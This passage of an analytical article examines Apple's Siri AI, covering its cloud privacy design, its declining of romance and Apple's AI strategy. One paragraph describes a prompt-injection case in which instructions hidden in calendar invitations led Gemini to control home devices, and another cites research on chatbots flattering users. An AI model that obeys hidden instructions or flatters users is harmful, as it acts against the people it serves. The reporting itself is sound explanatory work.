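| Google Cloud, for the hardest requests | Google | Apple's software, Nvidia's chips and Google's data centres |

Apple set out the design of Private Cloud Compute in 2024, when all of its servers used Apple's own chips. A request goes through roughly these steps:

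1. The phone decides that it can't handle the request alone and selects the data the server needs.
2. It checks that the server is running software that Apple has listed in a public log. If the software isn't in the log, the phone refuses to send anything.
3. It encrypts the request so that only the servers it has checked can read it. Another company relays the request, which hides the user's internet address from Apple.
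4. The server works out the answer, sends it back and deletes the data. Apple left out the usual tools that would let its engineers log in and look around.

A normal cloud service also encrypts data on the way to the server, but its staff can usually access the data once it arrives. Apple's design improves on this because it tries to make snooping technically impossible instead of just forbidding it.

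Google's role is harder to judge because Apple's June announcement doesn't mention Google's data centres. The announcement puts all the server models under Private Cloud Compute, so the promise that nobody can see the data presumably also covers the model that runs in those data centres. If so, Google houses and powers the servers but can't read the requests. Because Siri AI isn't the Gemini app, using it shouldn't add to a user's Google profile.

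### What outsiders can check

Since October 2024, Apple has let outside researchers test its privacy promise by giving them copies of the server software, some of the source code and a way to run the system on a Mac. It offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws.

Researchers can use these to look for places where the software might store or leak data. They can't physically inspect the servers, and much of the software comes without source code, so they have to work out what it does from the finished program. Verification shows only that a server runs the published software, which could still have an undiscovered bug.

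Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, admired the design when Apple announced it but disliked that users might never learn when their data had left the phone. Apple later added a report to the iPhone's privacy settings that lists recent requests to its servers, but few people will open it.

A more serious doubt concerns hardware in another company's data centre. In October 2025, researchers in the United States described an attack called TEE.fail, in which they placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted the secret keys that such servers use to prove they are secure, and showed that this also undermined the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. The attack can't be carried out over the internet because it requires physical access to the server, but the owner of a data centre has that access. If Siri AI's protection in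 Google Cloud relies on similar methods, users are trusting Google's staff and physical security as well as Apple's cryptography.

Private Cloud Compute also protects only the data that goes through it. In August 2025 Yoav Magid of Lumia Security reported that the old Siri was sending the text of dictated WhatsApp messages to other Apple servers. Apple blamed the way outside apps connected to Siri and said Apple Intelligence wasn't involved. That may be a fair technical distinction, but few people dictating a message would know which Apple system was handling it.

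### When the assistant reads the mail

Unlike a search engine, which uses what people type into it, Siri AI can also draw on things they never typed, including what other people wrote to them. A woman who texts her brother about her divorce hasn't agreed to let his assistant use the message. If his phone processes it locally, she has probably lost very little privacy. But he can now find everything she has written to him about the divorce by asking one question, and so can anyone who picks up his unlocked phone.

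The screen is even more sensitive, because almost anything can be on it. Siri's conversation history is also a new record to protect. *Apple’s New Siri AI Is Ready to Get Personal* notes that the standalone Siri app lets users go back to past conversations, as ChatGPT does.

An assistant that reads email creates a security problem that encryption can't solve. A language model doesn't reliably distinguish an email's content from its user's instructions, so a stranger can hide instructions in an email that the assistant may obey. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In 2025 researchers in Israel hid instructions in Google Calendar invitations. When the user asked Gemini to summarise the week's events, the hidden text could make it switch off the lights or open the shutters. Google said it had added defences before the researchers published.

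Private Cloud Compute wouldn't stop an attack like this, because the server would be processing the request as Apple intended. Limiting what the assistant can do and having it ask the user before it acts would protect better. That makes HomeView's refusal to open Joanna Stern's front door look more sensible.

According to iClarified, Federighi told Segall that people should be sceptical of unsolicited calls, messages and emails, since leaked databases help scammers sound convincing. This good advice also applies to Siri AI, because it searches the inbox where such emails arrive.

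The security risk gives Apple a decent argument against opening this access to every company that asks. John Battelle, a founding editor of Wired, argues in *Who Should Govern Us, Apple or…The Government?* (2026) that Apple would also rather keep out competitors, which the European rules would let in with the customer's permission. He thinks Apple is betting that people would rather trust a profit-driven company than an elected government to guard their data.

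Apple would make money from keeping rivals out, but its privacy objection could also be valid, since a rival with access to Messages might well copy users' messages to its own servers. One test of Apple's motives would be whether it gave the same access to a competitor whose model ran entirely on the iPhone, or on servers that met Apple's own standards. The privacy objection would then be much weaker, but Apple would have just as much commercial reason to refuse.

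### An assistant that turns down romance

Apple's restraint is clearest in its decision not to make Siri AI a companion. Federighi told Segall that many chatbots concentrate on engagement and sycophancy (flattery and too much agreement). 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi and Greg Joswiak talk Siri AI and more* quotes him as saying they may encourage people to reveal things about themselves and use that "to establish a connection". He said "Siri's not up for that" if someone approaches it as a romantic partner.

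John Ternus repeated the point in a September interview on the French programme Clique. He also acknowledged in the interview that apps compete for people's attention and that parents still have to protect sleep and time outdoors, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple CEO John Ternus on the iPhone Duo* (2026).

Some evidence suggests that the software behaves as described. *Apple Reminds Siri AI That It's A Software* (Saleem, 2026) reported that Apple tells the assistant it doesn't experience emotions or have a body, gender, nationality or personal history. *Apple’s upgraded Siri is built for business, won't be your AI girlfriend* (Bonggolto, 2026) reported that Siri AI can end a conversation, and that some early testers were locked out of a thread after inappropriate requests. The headline of *Siri AI will shoot down any attempts to try and date it* (Pritchard, 2026) adds that other chatbots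 "aren't always so forthright".

These reports are mostly about flirting, which is easy to recognise. A lonely person may never flirt, but may ask Siri AI thirty small questions a day because it always answers, and no single request would cross a line. Cutting off a conversation can also harm someone in distress, so a good assistant needs to decline romance while still helping people who need it.

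Siri AI also has better material for a close relationship with its users than almost any chatbot. Their messages and photos are already on the phone, so it doesn't have to encourage them to reveal things. Apple has given it more expressive voices, which Arico (2026) objects to in *Dear Apple, I Hate Your New AI Assistant*, arguing that robots shouldn't be "human-sounding". An assistant that sounds warm but insists it has no feelings is slightly odd, though a flat voice would be unpleasant to hear every day.

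Some research supports Apple's concern. In a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI found that those who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. The trial can't show that heavy use caused the loneliness, since lonely people may talk to ChatGPT more. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment, which is about 1.2 million people out of 800 million weekly users.

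Restraint may put Apple at a disadvantage. Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' behaviour about 50% more often than other people did, and that participants rated the flattering answers more highly. People could therefore rate an assistant that doesn't flatter them below one that does, even if the first gives better advice.

Joswiak told Segall that Apple can do this because its motives differ from those of companies that have to keep people inside an app. He is largely right, since Apple makes most of its money when someone buys a device. But it also takes an App Store commission from AI companion apps, including some that act as romantic partners, which Siri AI won't do. Appfigures estimated that companion apps earned $82 million on phones in the first half of 2025.

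Federighi has also resisted the word "chatbot". *Craig Federighi on Siri AI* (Spoonauer, 2026) quotes him as calling Siri "an integral but conversational tool that you use in the moment". On the same day, Apple gave Siri its own app with a saved history. People can use such an app for errands, but they would also use it for long conversations.

### What people dislike about AI

Chow set Apple's pitch against a "populist AI backlash". In the profile, that phrase links to a TIME cover story about the popular movement against AI data centres.

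Local opposition has already stopped some data centres. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks these disputes, counted $98 billion in American projects that opponents blocked or delayed in about three months of 2025. Residents mostly complain about electricity bills, water, noise and land. Apple itself gave up on a planned €850 million data centre in Athenry, Ireland, in 2018 after three years of objections and court cases.

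Surveys show that the unease goes well beyond people who live near a building site:

| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 5,023 American adults | Does more AI in daily life make you more excited or concerned? | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited |
| NBC News, February–March 2026 | 1,000 registered American voters | Do AI's benefits outweigh its risks? | 57% said the risks are greater, 34% the benefits |
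| Gallup, March 2026 | About 1,000 American adults | Do you favour or oppose an AI data centre in your area? | About 70% opposed |

These results don't mean people will refuse to use AI. Many ChatGPT users must be among those concerned about it, just as many people who complain about traffic and petrol prices still drive to work.

Two other answers in the Pew survey matter more for Apple. Nearly three-quarters of respondents were willing to let AI help them at least a little with day-to-day activities. Half thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and only 5% thought it would make them better at it. An assistant that helps with tasks such as finding a hotel booking, but doesn't act as a friend, fits these opinions well. However, Pew asked about AI in general, not about which assistant people would choose or what they would give up for one like this.

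In September, Lovejoy (2026), in *Siri AI won't be your friend, and here's why that really matters*, similarly cited what he called a "worrying" survey of Americans by Elon University and The Washington Post as a reason to welcome Apple's decision not to make Siri AI a companion.

### Lovejoy's case for Apple

Six weeks later, in his column about the "wild west of AI", Lovejoy extended the argument from companionship to AI as a whole. He accepted that predicting its future is risky but thought Apple "absolutely right about the dangers". He also repeated the suggestion that Apple wanted to be on the right side of the backlash.

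InternetUA's *Apple попереджає про небезпеки ШІ на тлі зростання невдоволення технологічними перегонам* (2026) describes the dangers in more detail, though it isn't always clear which points are Lovejoy's and which are its own. Employers may need fewer programmers and marketers. Giordano Scarciotti, a professor cited in the article, worries that young researchers may lose the motivation to enter the field if AI can solve in days what took scientists years. Eventually, fewer people would be able to check what AI produces. Beginners who let AI write their code may never learn to find a difficult bug. Companies that see these risks may still rush out new models because they fear falling behind.

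The argument about the race is the most useful to Apple. If companies cut back on safety testing because their rivals might get ahead, it helps to have a very rich company that doesn't feel it must lead, because it shows investors and customers that a business can survive without the newest model.

The argument about lost skills helps Apple much less. Siri AI's weakness at programming doesn't make a junior programmer's job safer, since the employer will use Claude or ChatGPT instead. Apple can also use powerful AI to build the modest assistant it sells to the public. Federighi told Segall that even Apple's engineers were finding that AI already did well what they had spent decades learning.

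Lovejoy's praise also goes beyond what Joswiak is known to have said. InternetUA describes Apple in its headline as warning of the dangers of AI, but Joswiak's quoted remarks contain no warning about jobs, research or safety. Lovejoy's argument for caution is reasonable, but it is largely his own rather than Joswiak's.

Some critics of the AI industry nevertheless like Siri AI. In *AI is a nuanced problem*, AppleInsider writer Wesley Hilliard (2026) attributes the technology to "theft and environmental destruction" but suggests that Siri AI "might be the closest thing we have to ethical AI".

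The two views are hard to fully reconcile. Siri AI was trained partly with Google's models, and Google is one of the companies Hilliard blames for ruining the internet. Two novelists also sued Apple in September 2025, alleging that it had used pirated copies of their books as training data. "Closest" may still be right if Hilliard means that Apple handles personal data better than its rivals, but that is a separate issue from how a company obtained its training data.

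### Selling reassurance without leaving the industry

The most damaging objection to the pitch is that Apple benefits from public unease about AI while depending on the companies that cause it. Someone in Virginia might buy an iPhone partly because Apple seems less reckless than Google, and then campaign against a Google data centre near their home. When they ask Siri AI a difficult question, the answer may come from a similar data centre, and part of what they paid for the phone helps Apple pay Google.

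Apple has a partial defence. Requests that the phone handles itself need no data centre, and an assistant that gives short answers uses less computing than one designed to prolong the conversation. If everyone used AI only for the small tasks Siri handles, the industry would need fewer buildings, though someone would still have to train the powerful models behind Siri AI.

Joswiak's "lunatic fringe" remark also doesn't address the arguments of people who take superintelligence seriously. Some hope that it will cure diseases and end poverty, while others fear that humans will lose control of it. Both groups think the subject is important, and an insult gives them no reason to change their minds.

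The fear extends beyond Silicon Valley. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support for it. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. The institute also polled 2,000 American adults, and 64% said that superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe or should never exist. A campaign group's own poll deserves some caution, but this one suggests that many of Joswiak's "everyday people" also have opinions about superintelligence.

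As Apple's marketing chief, Joswiak didn't have to settle what AI will mean for humanity, and he couldn't have done so in a short remark in a magazine profile. But Apple had a better answer available. In June, with Joswiak beside him, Federighi compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which displaced many people over about 80 years, and said that this change was happening much faster. He thought it reasonable for students to wonder whether they had studied the right thing. He took the worry seriously and expected AI to change a great deal, though he offered no remedy, only his belief that it "all has a happy ending".

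## A chosen strategy or an explanation for being late

Apple promised a personal version of Siri in June 2024 and then failed to deliver it. In October 2026, its executives told TIME that they weren't concerned about the leading AI developers, and they made Siri AI sound like the assistant Apple had always meant to build. Apple may have chosen from the start to put integration, its practice of designing hardware, software and services together, ahead of model strength. Or it may have tried to build a capable assistant, fallen short and then presented the result as a choice.

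Nobody has to have lied for the second version to be true. People often find good reasons for a position they reached by accident. Still, the two readings lead us to expect different behaviour from Apple:

| | If Apple chose this from the start | If Apple adopted the account later |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | Executives put integration first before the failure and say much the same afterwards | They play down chatbots and strong models mainly after the failure |
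| Delays | Other products don't wait for a stronger assistant | Products that rely on the assistant wait until it improves |
| Spending | Low and steady throughout | A rush to catch up, with Apple's own money or a partner's model |

### Device first, before ChatGPT

Apple favoured AI that works on the device well before ChatGPT existed. In June 2015 Craig Federighi announced that the iPhone would make suggestions based on the user's mail and calendar, and promised that Apple wouldn't mine that information in the cloud. Apple had no failed AI project to excuse at the time, so this is good evidence that the approach was a chosen strategy.

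Critics also asked early on whether the approach was a strategy or a weakness. When Apple postponed its first HomePod speaker in November 2017, Fortune (2017) called this a "long running debate". The article credited Apple for refusing to ship an unfinished product in a market where the company lagged badly, but suspected that Siri was part of the reason it lagged. Apple released the speaker the following February, and reviewers praised the sound but complained about Siri.

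Tim Cook, then chief executive, presented Apple Intelligence at the developer conference in June 2024. He said that Apple's AI had to understand the user's routine, relationships and communications, and called it "personal intelligence". In EFTM's example, a user asks when Mum's flight lands, and Siri identifies Mum and finds the flight in a message.

Cook made the argument about personal context before the new Siri failed, as the first reading predicts. But ChatGPT was already 18 months old, and Axios' *Delays cast a cloud over Apple Intelligence* (2025) notes that Apple was trailing its major competitors when it announced its plans. A company without a chatbot has a motive to praise other kinds of AI, so Cook's speech is weaker evidence for that reading than Federighi's promise nine years earlier.

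### The advertisement and the lawsuits

Apple began advertising the new Siri before it had one. It marketed the iPhone 16 in September 2024 as built for Apple Intelligence. In one advertisement, the actor Bella Ramsey asks Siri for the name of a man from a meeting at a café a couple of months earlier. Siri answers at once, although no customer's iPhone could do this.

In March 2025 Apple admitted that the personal features would take longer than it had thought and would arrive "in the coming year". It also took down the video of the advertisement. According to Axios, Bloomberg reported that executives had called the delay "ugly" and "embarrassing" in a meeting with worried staff.

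Three months later Greg Joswiak told EFTM, "We're not trying to impress people with AI." That fairly describes Apple's features for proofreading an email or translating a call, but not its marketing in the autumn of 2024, when it used an unfinished AI feature to help sell a phone.

Customers in the United States sued within weeks of the delay, alleging that Apple's advertising had led them to buy iPhones for features that didn't exist. Shareholders sued in June 2025, claiming that Apple had misled them about how soon the new Siri would be ready. The National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's own watchdog, reviewed Apple's claims and recommended in April 2025 that Apple change or drop the words "available now", which had appeared above features that weren't all available. Apple disagreed with some of the findings but said it would comply.

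These disputes are about what Apple told people, so neither a verdict nor a settlement would show why it makes the kind of AI it does. But they weaken the idea that Apple, which thought a capable assistant would sell phones, was content to go without one.

Federighi played down the missing Siri features when Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal asked about them in June 2025. In *Apple Execs on What Went Wrong With Siri, iOS 26 and More* (Stern, 2025), he says they took up about four minutes of a 100-minute presentation, or 4%. By his own figures, Apple had spent about 40 minutes on Apple Intelligence and eight on Siri, so the missing features took up a tenth of the time spent on AI and half of the time spent on Siri.

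### Why the first version failed

Federighi explained the technical problem in Tom's Guide's *Apple WWDC Interview*, also from June 2025. Apple had planned two versions of Siri's architecture. The first worked well enough to demonstrate in June 2024, and Apple expected to release it by December or, failing that, by spring. Engineers spent months getting it to act in more apps and search more accurately. In the spring they concluded that more work would not make it good enough, and Apple moved to the second version.

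He told Stern that the software became unreliable when people strayed from the expected requests. Users can ask Siri anything, and the answer might be in any message or file on the phone. Joswiak said the error rate was unacceptable. He denied that the 2024 demonstration was "demoware", software that exists only to be shown. He told EFTM "I would make that call again" about the decision to wait.

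According to Bloomberg, Federighi told Apple's staff that August that the first version had joined two systems, one for Siri's existing commands and another built on large language models. A single request can easily need both. For example, "Remind me to leave when Mum's flight lands" combines an ordinary reminder with a search that the old Siri couldn't have handled, and both systems would have to interpret the request the same way.

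This history is awkward for the claim that personal context matters more than the model, because Apple had that context and couldn't use it dependably. Federighi told Stern that the company already had an index of the user's content, along with language models on the phone and on its servers.

Federighi blamed the architecture, though, not the models. The distinction is fair, since even an excellent model will fail if the software around it sends it the wrong request. But Apple later also rebuilt its models with Google's help. When the two companies announced their agreement in January 2026, AppleInsider wrote that Apple's own models had reportedly struggled. Apple probably had both problems, and outsiders can't tell which was worse.

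The rebuild also ran late. Bloomberg's *Apple’s Latest Attempt to Launch New Siri Runs Into Snags* (2026) reported in February that Apple had planned to release the new features in March, but that testing problems might delay some until May or September. Apple released Siri AI on 14 September, about 21 months after its first target.

### What Apple said it wasn't building

Apple had already made much of its October 2026 pitch in interviews in June 2025. When Stern asked whether Apple could keep up with its competitors, Joswiak replied that its strategy was "a little bit different". Apple used AI to improve features throughout its operating systems, he said, and there was "no app called Apple Intelligence". He said some people had confused this with a chatbot, but Apple had decided not to make one and had offered them ChatGPT instead. The published transcript attributes this answer to Federighi,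 but AppleInsider, which quotes it in full, credits Joswiak.

Federighi also drew a comparison with the internet, arguing that nobody had asked why Apple didn't have its own Amazon. He said it wasn't a problem if people used something other than Siri for some tasks. John Ternus made a bolder version of this argument to TIME, predicting that people would talk to another company's superintelligence on Apple devices.

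AppleInsider found the argument convincing and concluded that Apple was in "a totally different race". But *Apple admits it's not ready to roll out Siri AI* (Liedtke, 2025) quotes Dipanjan Chatterjee of Forrester Research, who called the silence around Siri at that month's conference "deafening". Francisco Jeronimo of IDC saw "careful calibration" and thought Apple still had a plan. Investors were more pessimistic, and Apple's shares had fallen 20% since the start of the year, though tariffs and court cases probably contributed as much as Siri did.

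Two other remarks to Stern don't fit the idea that Apple is running a different race. When Stern told the executives that people expected Siri to be at least as good as the competition, Federighi, according to the transcript, replied, "Oh, and I think ultimately it should be." He called this Apple's mission. Sixteen months later, Tom's Guide summed up Apple's position as Siri not needing to beat ChatGPT.

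Federighi also wanted credit for the strength of Apple's models. He described the one on its servers as "GPT-4o class in many regards", comparing it with a model that OpenAI had released 13 months earlier. The claim was modest, but he would have had no reason to make it if he thought model strength didn't matter.

Cook was more direct in private. At the staff meeting in August 2025, according to Bloomberg, he reminded employees that Apple had rarely been first, and that personal computers existed before the Mac and smartphones before the iPhone. He also told them that Apple "must" succeed in AI and would invest to do so. The speech supports both readings. Apple has often arrived late, but Cook's insistence on succeeding suggests he was uneasy about being late in AI.

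In April 2026, shortly before Apple named him its next chief executive, Ternus said, "We never think about shipping a technology," according to 9to5Mac's *John Ternus on AI said exactly what I wanted to hear*. Apple's executives have consistently said that AI should improve a product people already use.

They have been less consistent about chatbots. Federighi told Stern, "Our goal again, is not to create another chatbot." In June 2026 Apple gave Siri its own app with saved conversations. Joswiak's sentence is literally true, because the app is called Siri and not Apple Intelligence. But a year after telling people who wanted a chatbot that they had misunderstood its strategy, Apple gave them something very close to one.

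### HomeView's two-year wait

HomeView is a better test than the interviews because delaying a finished product costs money and describing a strategy doesn't. MacRumors' *Apple's Long-Delayed HomeView Was Already Being Tested in 2024* (2026) reports on a document from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves wireless devices in the United States. The document shows that the display went through regulatory testing in October 2024, with software from the generation Apple released that autumn. Apple began selling the display 25 months later.

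The planned dates moved together with Siri's:

| When | The new Siri | HomeView |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Apple expects to release it by December | Hardware in regulatory testing |
| Spring 2025 | Apple announces the delay | First planned release, postponed |
| March 2026 | Planned release, missed after problems in testing | Second planned release, postponed |
| Autumn 2026 | Released on 14 September | On sale from 13 November |

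HomeView's planned dates come from unnamed sources. Bloomberg's *Apple Postpones Smart Home Display Launch as It Waits for New AI* (2026) reported both postponements and attributed them to the unfinished Siri, "an integral piece of the device's interface". Engadget's *Apple reportedly delays its planned smart display launch to fall* said the hardware had reportedly been ready for months by then. Siegler complained in *Apple is Writing Product Checks That Siri Can't Cash* that Apple's AI troubles were now holding up its hardware, but noted that Apple had never announced the earlier dates.

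Apple's executives came close to confirming the cause in an October 2026 interview with The Verge. Christoffel (2026), in *Apple explains why HomeView couldn’t launch until now*, took their answers to mean that HomeView had needed Siri AI's personal context and conversational ability. Schwarzenbach (2026), in *Apple HomeView*, called them official confirmation of the Bloomberg reports. That is a bit strong, because the only executive Schwarzenbach quotes is Lilian Rincon, who runs product marketing for AI, saying how nice it was to ask Siri in natural language to change the thermostat. Her remark explains why HomeView is better with Siri AI, but not why Apple couldn't sell it without Siri AI.

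There may have been other causes. AppleInsider's *Designing HomeView was a hard but fun journey, says Apple* (2026) describes years of work on audio and privacy as well as on Siri AI. A company that has missed its dates would naturally prefer to talk about the engineering, and work on audio and privacy wouldn't explain why the display was delayed each time Siri was. Siri was therefore very likely the main reason.

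TechRadar's *‘The vault for which no one has a key’* attributes the wait to Apple's habit of releasing products when they can do the most good rather than rushing to be first. That explanation could be right for HomeView, which Apple hadn't promised, but it doesn't fit Siri, which Apple announced, advertised and then withdrew.

### How much a display needs a good model

Amazon had sold smart displays since 2017 and Google since 2018, years before large language models made their assistants conversational. People used them to set timers, watch recipe videos and look at photos. Apple could have released a similar display in 2025 with the old Siri, which it had already shipped on the HomePod, but it seems to have decided that such a product wasn't worth selling.

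AppleInsider gave a good reason in January 2026. People mostly talk to a display in a shared room, because they use it from across the kitchen, often with wet hands. If the voice assistant is poor and they have to walk over and touch the screen, they have bought "a compromised iPad", whereas an iPhone with a poor assistant is still an excellent phone.

Apple doesn't sell HomeView in the EU, where iPhones lack Siri AI. Schwarzenbach argues that Apple could have released the display there anyway if Siri AI were only a pleasant extra. The assistant is missing this time because of regulation, but Apple withheld the hardware, as it had in 2025.

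So model quality mattered enough to delay the release of a finished product by more than a year. That is strong evidence against the idea that personal context can make up for almost any weakness in the model. Apple needed the assistant to meet some minimum standard, and the old Siri didn't meet it.

HomeView is much weaker evidence of how far above that minimum an assistant needs to be. Siri AI is still in beta, and early reviews put it behind Google's and Amazon's assistants at general questions and household tasks, yet Apple released the display. AppleInsider's *Simplicity and Siri AI are the HomeView's killer features, says Apple* (2026) reports that executives call the assistant the "magic" of the product. Apple evidently doesn't think even such a central feature has to be the best available.

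Waiting also cost Apple little. A million HomeViews at $299 would bring in about $300 million, less than 0.1% of Apple's revenue in its 2026 financial year. Apple never held back an iPhone for Siri, because that would have cost it tens of billions of dollars. It released the iPhone 16 and the whole iPhone 17 range while the new assistant was unfinished. Apple held back only the display, which suggests that it considers a good model essential mainly for devices that people control by voice.

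### Which part Apple chose

Apple's spending is more consistent with a chosen strategy than with an explanation for being late. It spent about $13.3 billion on property and equipment in its 2018 financial year and $12.7 billion in 2025, with lower figures in between. Those figures show no sign of the rush to build data centres that other companies joined after ChatGPT. Money can't have been the obstacle. Stern pointed out that Apple had more engineers and cash than most companies and asked Federighi why it couldn't make the new Siri work. Federighi replied that nobody was yet doing this kind of automation really well.

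But capital spending doesn't measure everything Apple did to catch up. It abandoned one architecture, built another and turned to Google for help with the models. Some of this is now a running cost. Six Colors' *He admit it!* (2026) quotes Kevan Parekh, Apple's chief financial officer, explaining that the cloud costs of Siri AI will count towards the cost of services as more customers get it. Apple will also treat the assistant as part of what device buyers pay for, and will spread a portion of the revenue from the sale over the device's life.

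A defender of Apple could reply that all of this is consistent. A company that chooses integration still needs an assistant that works, and it can want a good enough model without wanting the best one. Rebuilding Siri, postponing HomeView and working with Google are what a company with this strategy would do if its first attempt failed.

That defence is largely right, but it means giving up the most striking part of the pitch, Apple's lack of concern about trailing. Apple has preferred integration for at least a decade, and we have good reason to think the preference is sincere. The lack of concern is much newer. In 2024 Apple advertised a capability it didn't have, in 2025 Cook told staff that Apple had to succeed in AI, and in November 2026 Bloomberg's Mark Gurman reported that Ternus was pressing Federighi to move faster, all of which suggest concern. Most likely, Apple chose the kind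 of assistant it wanted, misjudged how good a model that assistant would need, and began to sound calm about models once it had found a supplier.

### Record sales, mostly before Siri AI

Apple (2026) reported on 2 November that revenue rose 12% to $114.5 billion in the September quarter and reached a record $479 billion for the financial year. Six Colors' *Apple announces record $114.5B fourth-quarter results* (2026) reports that quarterly iPhone revenue rose 17.5%. These sales figures alone do not establish that customers have endorsed Apple's approach to AI.

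The timing makes it hard to credit Siri AI for the iPhone's growth. Jason Snell of Six Colors notes that the iPhone had four straight quarters of roughly 20% growth. Three of those quarters ended before Apple released Siri AI. The fourth ended on 26 September, so the assistant was available for only the last 13 of its 91 days, and at first people had to join a waiting list.

Higher prices and limited supply also make the figures hard to interpret. Apple raised Mac and iPad prices in June, and the iPhone 18 costs about $100 more than earlier generations, according to ABC News' *Apple posts strong Q4 revenue in first earnings report for new CEO* (2026). Snell thinks it's impossible to say how much of the growth came from prices, because Apple doesn't publish unit sales. Apple also couldn't make enough products to meet demand.

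Strong sales do show that a poor Siri did Apple little harm. The best evidence comes from Greater China, where Apple's revenue rose 28% to $82.4 billion for the year, compared with 15% growth for the company as a whole, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter. Siri AI isn't available in mainland China, so people there were buying iPhones for other reasons, although they couldn't easily use ChatGPT or Gemini on a rival's phone either.

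But this evidence fits both readings. The sales suggest either that Apple's plan to do without the best model was sound, or that its failure to build a good assistant in time did it little harm.

Analysts have mostly assessed Apple's strategy on financial grounds. Jacob Bourne of Emarketer told the Associated Press that Apple's "tepid approach" to spending on AI infrastructure protects its cash flow, while partnerships such as the one with Google's parent company improve its AI with less financial risk. Investors had recently been selling technology shares because they doubted that the AI boom would pay for itself, so Apple's restraint looked better in November 2026 than it had in June 2025.

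Apple's restraint hasn't protected it from the costs of the AI boom. AI data centres have helped cause a worldwide shortage of memory chips, which is partly why Apple raised its prices. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its products and services, was 47.9% in the September quarter, and Apple expects between 45% and 46% in the following quarter. Ternus told analysts that memory would keep getting more expensive after that quarter.

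It is too early to judge the strategy by Apple's home business. Revenue from wearables, home products and accessories fell 8% in the September quarter, but HomeView went on sale after the quarter ended. Snell sees the decline as a good reason for Apple to expand in the home. The December quarter will be the first with Siri AI available throughout, but it will also include the first sales of HomeView and the $1,999 iPhone Duo, so even a record quarter would be hard to credit to the assistant.
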